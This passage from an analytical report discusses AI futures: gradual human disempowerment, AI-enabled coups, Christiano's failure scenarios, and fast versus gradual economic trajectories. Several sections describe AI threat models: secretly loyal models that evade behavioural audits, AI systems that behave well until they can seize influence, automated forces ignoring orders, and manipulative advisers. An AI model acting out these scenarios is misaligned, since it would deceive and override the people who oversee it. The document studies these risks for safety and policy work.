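People who lose influence in one of these areas can normally use another to get it back. Workers with no bargaining power can vote for a party that promises to protect them, and voters whom politicians ignore can start a campaign. But the workers' party would depend on taxes from AI companies, and the campaign would have to reach people through media that AI largely produces. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. They think that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this loss of influence,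 and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### A state that lives on AI companies' taxes

Imagine a country that taxes wages at 30 per cent and company profits at 25 per cent. AI then replaces most of its workers, and three AI companies of equal size end up earning all the profits.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $500 billion | $100 billion |
| Tax on wages | $150 billion | $30 billion |
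| Company profits | $200 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Tax on profits | $50 billion | $250 billion |
| Total revenue | $200 billion | $280 billion |
| Share of revenue from wages | 75% | 11% |

The government is now richer and could pay its citizens generous benefits. But a six-month general strike would now cost it $15 billion in tax on wages, about 5 per cent of its budget, down from $75 billion, or more than a third. If one AI company left the country, the government would lose $83 billion, or 30 per cent of its budget.

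Parliament then considers a bill that would keep people in charge of important decisions at these companies. One company threatens to leave, and ministers drop the bill. Voters can vote them out at the next election, but the new ministers will have the same budget and face the same threat. Nobody has taken a bribe or broken a law, and every AI system has done what its owner wanted.

The government has some leverage over the companies, because data centres are hard to move and it could seize them. That would transfer power from the companies to whichever officials controlled the data centres, and those officials would not need citizens' work or taxes either.

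Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that lives on income such as oil money. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state funded by AI with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to care about their citizens. The paper claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two countries better illustrate a different danger, that people could live comfortably and still have little say in how they are governed.

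Oil money doesn't always have this effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2008), a think tank, accepted that a state that doesn't need taxes doesn't have to allow political freedom. But it added that a rich state also has less need to repress its people, and pointed to Kuwait's unruly parliament as a possible model. The example looks weaker now, because Kuwait's emir dissolved that parliament in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

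How freely rulers can spend the money may matter more than where it comes from. *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* quotes two political scientists, Jensen and Wantchekon, who think oil supports authoritarian rule mainly because rulers can decide who gets the proceeds. Strict rules about who gets the money might therefore help. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it puts its oil revenue into a fund with a limit on spending. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Every oil state has needed people for some of these things, so none shows what a state would do if it didn't need people at all.

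### Coups that need fewer people

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Within three hours, enough members had got inside to vote it down. When the Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office, it gave part of the credit for the vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Anyone who seizes power has to rely on people who can refuse, move slowly or warn the other side. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that the plot stays secret is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance is 82 per cent. Real coups succeed more often than the first figure suggests, because soldiers tend to side with whoever they expect to win, but a smaller plot is still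 much easier to keep secret. After a coup, a dictator still needs the army and the civil service to cooperate, and so has to keep them content.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove this restraint. One is for a leader to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. If Yoon had sent robots that obeyed only him to the parliament, no soldiers would have been there to hesitate. However, developers could also build military AI that refuses unlawful orders, perhaps more reliably than frightened conscripts would. Whether automation makes coups easier therefore depends on who decides what the systems will obey and who can check what they have been built to obey.

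A system could also have a hidden loyalty, secretly serving one person or group while working normally for everyone else. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), the first experimental test of this idea, auditors who could examine only the models' behaviour usually missed the loyalty, while checks on the training data reliably found it. Such checks protect the public only if they are done by someone not involved in planting the loyalty.

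Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest models. The head of an AI company or a government might use them for hacking, planning and designing weapons. Courts and rival companies would then face an opponent with better advice than any of them could get. AI companies already have some exclusive access to their unreleased models. This access becomes dangerous when the private models are far better than the public ones and only a handful of people control them.

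The people who mount such a coup might not keep control for long. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to restrain it. If the AI were misaligned, they would have removed most of the obstacles to an AI takeover.

### Going out with a whimper

Paul Christiano described a third possibility, in two parts, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He considered it more realistic than the usual picture of a powerful AI that takes its creators by surprise, which he thought was probably wrong.

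In the first part, AI becomes very good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly, but much less good at achieving what they really want. An AI trying to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can test thousands of messages and see which ones work. Trial and error helps little in working out whether Alice would improve Bob's life, because the answer takes years to appear and depends on what Bob values. Similarly, reported crime is easy to measure, but police can reduce it either by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them.

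People notice the first few problems like this and correct them. Eventually the system becomes too complicated to correct without AI, which is itself pursuing a measurable goal. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, because people do get richer for a while, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether AI serves the public any worse than shareholders or corrupt officials do.

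In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. They behave well as long as this brings them more influence, and stop when a war, disaster or serious cyberattack leaves people unable to recover from many systems failing at once. Christiano called this "going out with a bang", and it ends in an AI takeover. He also imagined a quiet version in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

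The whimper outwardly resembles gradual disempowerment but has a different cause. The AI systems in Christiano's scenario pursue a poor substitute for what people want, so better alignment would prevent the problem. In the tax example above, citizens lose their influence even though the AI systems do exactly what the companies want.

| Route | Do the AI systems do what their owners want? | Who ends up in control? |
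|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | They can | Possibly nobody, or a few owners and officials |
| AI-enabled coup | Yes, if the plotters are right to trust them | A few people |
| Christiano's whimper | Only as far as people can measure | Nobody in particular |
| Christiano's bang | No | AI systems |

### How much depends on speed?

A coup that relies on exclusive access to AI is easier when AI improves quickly, because even a short lead then gives a large advantage. If time horizons double every four months, a group that is six months ahead has a model with a horizon 2.8 times as long as its rivals'. If they double every 14 months, the same lead makes the horizon only 1.3 times as long. A president who wants an army loyal only to him needs less of a lead. He can replace soldiers with machines over several budgets, as long as nobody makes him share control of the machines.

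Gradual disempowerment can happen even if AI improves slowly, because a company replaces its staff whenever AI becomes better value. The process may still be quick by ordinary standards. thezvi's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares "gradual" with the "slow" in "slow takeoff", which can mean only a few years.

Steady progress in AI can also cause sudden changes in employment. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that use people, machines or both, finds that the outcome depends on how well people and machines work together. Where mixed firms do best, they replace people a few at a time as AI improves. Where firms do best with only people or only machines, human firms can survive for years and then disappear together. For example, if human firms make a product for $100, and AI firms' costs start at $120 and fall by 5 per cent a year, the human firms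 are still cheaper after three years but not after four. A government that watched employment in such an industry would see almost no warning.

Christiano thought fast progress would make his scenarios worse, but even a transition lasting several years scared him. If progress was fast enough, he expected the same basic problems to occur inside one AI laboratory, before AI had spread through the economy.

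A longer process gives people more chances to interrupt it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while society changes. Millions of people who lost their jobs might block the construction of data centres or vote for parties that restrict AI. Anyone proposing a gradual scenario has to explain why such resistance would fail, which is harder to believe if people have thirty years to organise than if they have three.

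### People would still have votes and property

People would keep their rights under gradual disempowerment. Adults could still vote, and shareholders in AI companies would keep their shares and might become very rich. A majority of voters could tax the companies and give everyone an income.

The usual reply is that rights are worth little to people who can't use them effectively. Christiano imagined investors who try to change the world with their profits, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people could remain numerous, prosperous and formally in charge after losing any real influence over where civilisation was going.

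But the paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence, which makes legal rights harder to dismiss. If a majority ignores politics for twenty years and then votes to break up the AI companies, it has not been permanently disempowered as long as the government obeys the vote. Someone would still have to carry out the decision, and an automated civil service and army could prevent that more easily than human ones could.

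*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys ways to support people as AI takes over production, research and decision-making, and wages stop being their main income. Such policies could prevent poverty, but they would not by themselves keep people in control, because a government could later end the payments people live on.

It also matters who has a claim on AI's profits. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models several taxes, including one on the value AI produces. If the government pays the proceeds to households, inequality falls the most, but the country builds up no public savings. If it puts them in a national fund, the country regains more ownership of its economy, but inequality falls less in the near term. The fund would also leave officials in control of a great deal of money, which is what allows rulers in some oil states to stay in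 power. Giving people their own shares would avoid this, though a government that no longer needed its citizens might take the shares back.

### Could AI advisers make citizens stronger?

AI could also help people defend their interests. A tenant could get legal advice as good as the landlord's, and a voter could ask an AI to read a 900-page bill and explain who would gain from it. If several companies offered such advisers, people could drop any that misled them.

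This works best where people can check the advice. A tenant soon learns whether an argument won in court, but a voter may never learn whether an adviser's account of a trade treaty was fair. When people can't check, competition favours the adviser they like best, which may not be the most accurate one.

Even good advice can leave people less capable on their own. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who relies on an AI adviser. It measures the person's loss by comparing the outcome with what they could have achieved alone, judged by their original goals. The adviser can change the person, or leave their goals unchanged but reduce what they can do without help. Suppose someone could achieve 60 per cent of their goals alone and 80 per cent with an adviser, but after years of relying on it, they could achieve only 30 per cent alone. They are better off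 while the adviser is good, but if it turns against them or disappears, they are much worse off than if they had never used it.

There is some evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI. According to *The enrichment paradox* (2026), doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to help find growths in the bowel had a detection rate 21 per cent lower once the AI was gone. The paper also models skill loss in general, assuming that people need practice and some existing skill to learn, and that they forget what they don't use. In the model, people keep their skills until AI passes a threshold of ability, then lose them abruptly and can't easily recover them, unless they do a fifth of their tasks without AI, which preserves most of the skill. Nobody has measured such a threshold in a real society, but the remedy is easy enough to try. A ministry could have its staff draft every fifth regulation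 without AI.

### Work that people want people to do

Many people would probably keep paying for human priests, athletes, carers and teachers, even if machines did the work better. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* also says that machines may take longer to replace people in manual work than in mental work. So people may still have jobs after AI has taken over most office work.

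These jobs would provide income and status, but they would protect people's influence only if powerful institutions depended on the work. A government could ignore a strike by football players much more easily than one by judges, soldiers or election officials. Laws that keep people in those government posts might therefore preserve more human control than a much larger number of jobs in sport and entertainment, and they would also make coups harder.

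### Why would people let it happen?

If people can see that they are losing influence, they have a strong reason to stop handing it over. The argument for gradual disempowerment assumes that they would fail to act together, which is probably its hardest claim to establish.

Suppose ten companies can each save $10 million by replacing their managers with AI. Each time one does, all ten lose $2 million apiece, because people have less money to spend and laws become less predictable. A company gains $8 million by replacing its managers, whatever the others do. But if all ten do it, each saves $10 million, loses $20 million and ends up $10 million worse off. An honest AI adviser acting only in its own company's interest would recommend the replacement, so aligning every adviser with its owner would not solve the problem.

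However, the same advisers could tell the companies that an agreement would leave them all better off, and help them write one. People have solved similar problems before. Laws against child labour stopped factories from undercutting one another by employing children, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But those chemicals had affordable substitutes, whereas a country that limited AI might give up a lot of income and military strength. Christiano expected that some states would slow down and then rapidly fall behind.

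People may also act too late because each step looks harmless. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that they might not notice small losses of control until they have given up their authority. It says gradual loss of control still needs a clear formal framework, even for military systems alone. Without one, it is hard to tell a commander who uses AI well from one who only approves whatever it recommends.

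Partial disempowerment can be dangerous too. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one co-author accepts that the paper has too little on how the process relates to an AI takeover, and says he is interested in the process partly because he thinks it makes a takeover more likely. A country whose officials have forgotten how to work without AI and whose army is mostly machines would have very little to resist with if those machines stopped obeying.

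## What would a gradual trajectory look like?

An AI takeover and gradual disempowerment both require machines that can do almost everything better than people. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't expect such machines in any future that people can usefully plan for. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. They expect people to stay in control throughout. This is their median outcome, but they don't give a probability for it.

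### From a new method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and application turns them into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Adaptation comes last, as firms, laws and habits change to make good use of it. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example of each stage: a language model, an AI code editor, people making simple apps with AI, and "extreme personalization".

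A laboratory breakthrough directly speeds up only invention. Narayanan and Kapoor intend their argument to hold even if AI research becomes arbitrarily fast, so METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled doesn't refute it.

Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. One review covered about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most still rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old, partly because complicated models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. Epic, an American health-software company, made a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics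 for sepsis, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Regulators add further checks, as the FDA does for medical devices.

AI also improves more slowly when it has to practise in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any person after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars have improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but over more than two decades, because companies couldn't collect data faster without putting thousands of unsafe cars on the road. In offices, much of the knowledge an AI would need isn't written down, and the AI may have to learn it separately in each organisation.

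### Factory electrification, 1882 to the 1920s

Reorganisation can take even longer. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which found that electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose sharply during the 1920s.

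In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts connected the shaft to the machines. At first, many owners only replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, which saved little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around the shaft. This required new buildings, different hiring and training, and years of experiments with layouts.

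If AI kept to the same timetable, starting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it would reach the halfway mark around 2060. It is already well ahead of that pace. A survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, though only for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electricity took nearly twenty years to reach a similar share of factory power. Shares of working hours and factory power aren't really comparable, but AI has an obvious advantage because it reaches people through computers they already own.

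That advantage helps with adoption more than with reorganisation. A law firm that gives everyone a chatbot but otherwise works as before is like the factory owner who replaced only the engine.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, rejects the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly. It argues that AI as good as the best managers and engineers could redesign a factory, which an electric motor couldn't, and that a firm using it might reorganise in months. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could get that good only through long experience in the real world.

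Most of these speed limits don't apply to AI companies. They can use a new model for research as soon as they have trained it, usually without a regulator's permission, and their staff already know the tools. An intelligence explosion would begin at these companies, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms wouldn't prevent one.

### Directing AI for a living

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. Before the Industrial Revolution most jobs involved manual labour, but factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots, checking quality and dealing with breakdowns. Besides driving, truck drivers inspect the vehicle, look after the cargo, handle paperwork and talk to customers, and these tasks will be harder to automate than motorway driving.

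People would also spend more time specifying what they want, which can already be a large part of commissioning software. They would not approve every decision an AI made, because doing so would either cancel out the time saved or become a formality. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend audits before a system goes into service, as well as monitoring and limits on access.

They think market forces will push most companies in this direction. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did best. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. But they acknowledge that social media went differently. Everyone can see whose car crashed, but researchers still argue about what harm recommendation algorithms do. An AI that gives slightly bad advice to millions of people would be more like social media.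 They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies may have the strongest reasons to hand over decisions quickly.

People can direct AI in this way only if it doesn't become much more capable than people assisted by AI. Besides their prediction about forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

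Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it, because people often give to charity willingly. A stricter test would measure whether AI can get people to do something that leaves them clearly worse off, such as handing over a password.

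### Why they prefer resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could help settle the question. They would put most of the effort into resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They recommend measures that would help whether or not superintelligence is possible: protecting the free press and whistleblowers, building technical expertise in government, setting up early-warning systems and requiring companies to report incidents.

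They also cautiously favour open models and more competition, which could make a superintelligence harder to control. But if AI is a normal technology, the opposite policy of limiting powerful AI to a few closely watched companies also has drawbacks. It concentrates power, and if thousands of products depend on the same model, a single flaw in it affects them all.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that such limits can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. They cite the response to internet worms, which caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies fixed flaws faster, paid people to report them and built safer browsers, and nobody had to restrict access to computers.

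They concede that the transition won't be smooth by default, and that attackers don't have to wait for slow adoption. A hospital may take years to approve an AI tool, while a criminal gang can use one the day it comes out. They therefore want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids defend themselves now.

Resilience works well against limited harm that people can recover from. It would help less if an AI could interfere with the recovery, as Paul Christiano fears.

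### Half the work, twice the output

Even if every firm adopted AI tomorrow, output might not rise much. Suppose a company has 100 workers, and each of its products takes an hour of design and an hour of assembly. The company makes 50 products an hour. AI then takes over all the design, instantly and at no cost. Output doubles to 100 products an hour if all the designers move to assembly, but stays at 50 if they can't do that work.

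The two tasks are strict complements, because no amount of extra design can replace assembly. In general, if AI does a share *a* of the work for free, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *a*). This limit is 2 when AI does 50 per cent of the work, 10 at 90 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back everything else. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that tasks can substitute for one another a little, with an elasticity of 0.3. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, and by their formula infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by about 18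 per cent. Both figures are probably too low, because they assume that nobody moves to other work.

They also simulated growth over time. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040.

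The paper is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to estimate how much work firms had automated in the past. They found that machines have been improving at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers across private business, but that figure falls to 0.1 points if the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate. The idea of weak links doesn't depend on these numbers, but a task is a weak link only as long as AI can't do it, so there would be no weak links if AI could do every task, including new ones.

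Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects a small effect for a simpler reason. In Fortune (2024), he estimated that AI could meaningfully affect 4.6 per cent of tasks in the American economy within ten years, and that it makes businesses about 14 per cent more productive at them. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over the decade. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI* reports his estimate that AI will raise GDP by 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over ten years.

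*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) derives its method from a standard result, Hulten's theorem. The method is sound for modest cost savings on existing tasks, but the inputs are weaker because they describe the AI of 2024 and earlier. If AI affected 20 per cent of tasks and made people 30 per cent more productive at them, the same multiplication would give a gain of 6 per cent over the decade. Jones and Tonetti cite the economists Aghion and Bunel, who changed some of Acemoglu's inputs and got a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate.

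### Slow adoption, fast revenue

The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026 on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50 per cent in early 2031. If it follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, it will get there around the end of 2029. Both paths are much faster than the adoption of electricity but don't suggest a sudden change.

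Large companies are adopting AI agents faster, though with little sign of higher profits. McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Weak links, the steps that AI doesn't speed up, could explain the gap between coding and releases. If writing code were 36 per cent of the work of releasing a program, making that part 2.8 times as fast would allow 30 per cent more releases. But downloads depend on whether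 people want more software, so weak links can't explain why they didn't rise to match.

Young workers may already be losing out. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no such loss across the workforce. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that unemployment is below 5 per cent, and that employment and wages are rising even in some jobs that looked vulnerable.

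Revenue is the best evidence that AI is spreading quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. In September, Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources.

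Anthropic's revenue grew about sevenfold while, over roughly the same months, the share of American firms using AI grew by less than a quarter. So much of the new revenue probably came from customers who already used AI and either began to use far more of it or switched from a rival. A survey of how many firms use AI can't detect this, because a firm that spends $20 a month on AI counts the same as one that spends $20 million.

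Together the two companies' revenue equals about 0.1 per cent of the world's output. If it tripled every year, it would pass 1 per cent around autumn 2028 and reach about 10 per cent two years later. A technology that takes decades to spread wouldn't bring in that much by 2030, so on a gradual trajectory revenue growth has to slow considerably over the next few years.

### Rapid change without a break

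Some people expect AI to transform the economy within about ten years, with no sudden jump. Sam Altman described something like this in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). He wrote that takeoff had already started, that AI able to work out new ideas would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do useful physical tasks might follow in 2027. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he thought people would still love their families and swim in lakes, and that the world would get rich fast enough to consider policies that were impossible before. He argued that people would get used to each step because exponential growth looks vertical when they look ahead but flat when they look back.

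That describes how the change might feel, but a gentle singularity could still be fast. Altman also imagined AI helping people do a decade of research in a year or even a month, which would meet this report's definition of an intelligence explosion.

The faster of Jones and Tonetti's simulations better illustrates what a middle course might look like. Income per person would roughly double during the 2030s. The slow takeoff that Christiano described in 2018 would be faster, with world output doubling in four years.

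Narayanan and Kapoor write in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a middle ground between their view and AI 2027 is hard to find. One difficulty is that an average of the two sides' dates would fit neither account, because they disagree about what sets the pace of progress. Superintelligence could arrive within a few years if automated research sets the pace, but progress could take decades if it depends on experience in the real world.

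### Where the two sides agree

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the AI 2027 team, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft.

They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, which they defined as AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as top humans and can do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. Until then, people whose tasks AI takes over can usually switch to other tasks, and research speeds up only moderately because something else always becomes the bottleneck. They also agreed that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed.

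All of them thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris in 2029. They expected early 2029 to look much like 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts already cast doubt on the prediction about science. The AI 2027 team barely agreed with this forecast at the time and has since moved its own dates much earlier.

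Their agreement about policy should last longer, because it doesn't depend on dates. They consider alignment unsolved and think current AI should not control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want independent audits and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI research can lead to superintelligence. The statement quotes the pair admitting that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

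### What each side expects by 2030

The fast column below is based on AI 2027 and the AI Futures Project's current dates. The gradual column is based on Narayanan and Kapoor, with growth from the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations.

| | Fast trajectory, 2027–2030 | Gradual trajectory, 2027–2030 | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027, then years of progress in months | AI does more of the research, but experiments and real-world data limit the pace | Anthropic progressing at about twice its old rate (METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times) |
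| Economic growth | Ordinary at first, then far faster than ever before | Close to the historical trend | World growth of roughly 3% a year |
| Jobs | AI becomes able to do all white-collar work, perhaps before 2028 | Work shifts towards directing and checking AI, with losses in some occupations | US unemployment below 5%; young workers in exposed jobs 19% behind their peers |
| Adoption | AI companies first, then whole industries within months | About half of US firms by around 2030, with little use in high-stakes decisions | 22% of US firms |
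| Regulation | Emergency decisions by a few officials and companies | Rules for each industry, revised over years | A voluntary US accord; EU high-risk rules postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

Ordinary growth and employment in 2027 would be weak evidence for either side, because both expect them until AI can do nearly everything. The speed of AI research should distinguish the two views sooner. If AI companies automate their research and progress still doesn't accelerate much further, that will be strong evidence against the fast view. If progress does accelerate, Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue that the economy will adapt slowly, but they will find it harder to argue that AI needs decades of experience in the outside world to become superintelligent.

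### Does gradual mean safe?

A slower transition gives people more chances to find and correct mistakes. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading is thought to have contributed, and regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. They had time to do this because the next generation of trading software wasn't already running the market.

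A gradual trajectory helps only if people use the extra time. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise regulators for acting too slowly on social media, where companies have used AI for many years to choose what people see. They think that if AI is a normal technology, the most important risks will be inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. Gradual disempowerment could also happen at this pace, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect harms of this kind to threaten humanity's survival.

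Slow economic gains don't rule out sudden disasters. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links, which delay the benefits of AI, may also make its dangers arrive sooner. A company has to improve nearly every step of its work before its output rises much, but an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman at programming and ordinary at everything else might add little to GDP but still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

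Even the jobs that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to do could become harder to fill. Someone who checks an AI's legal or engineering work needs years of experience, which people usually get by starting with simpler tasks. If firms give those tasks to AI and hire fewer people in their early twenties, they will save money now and have fewer experienced people to supervise AI in the 2040s.
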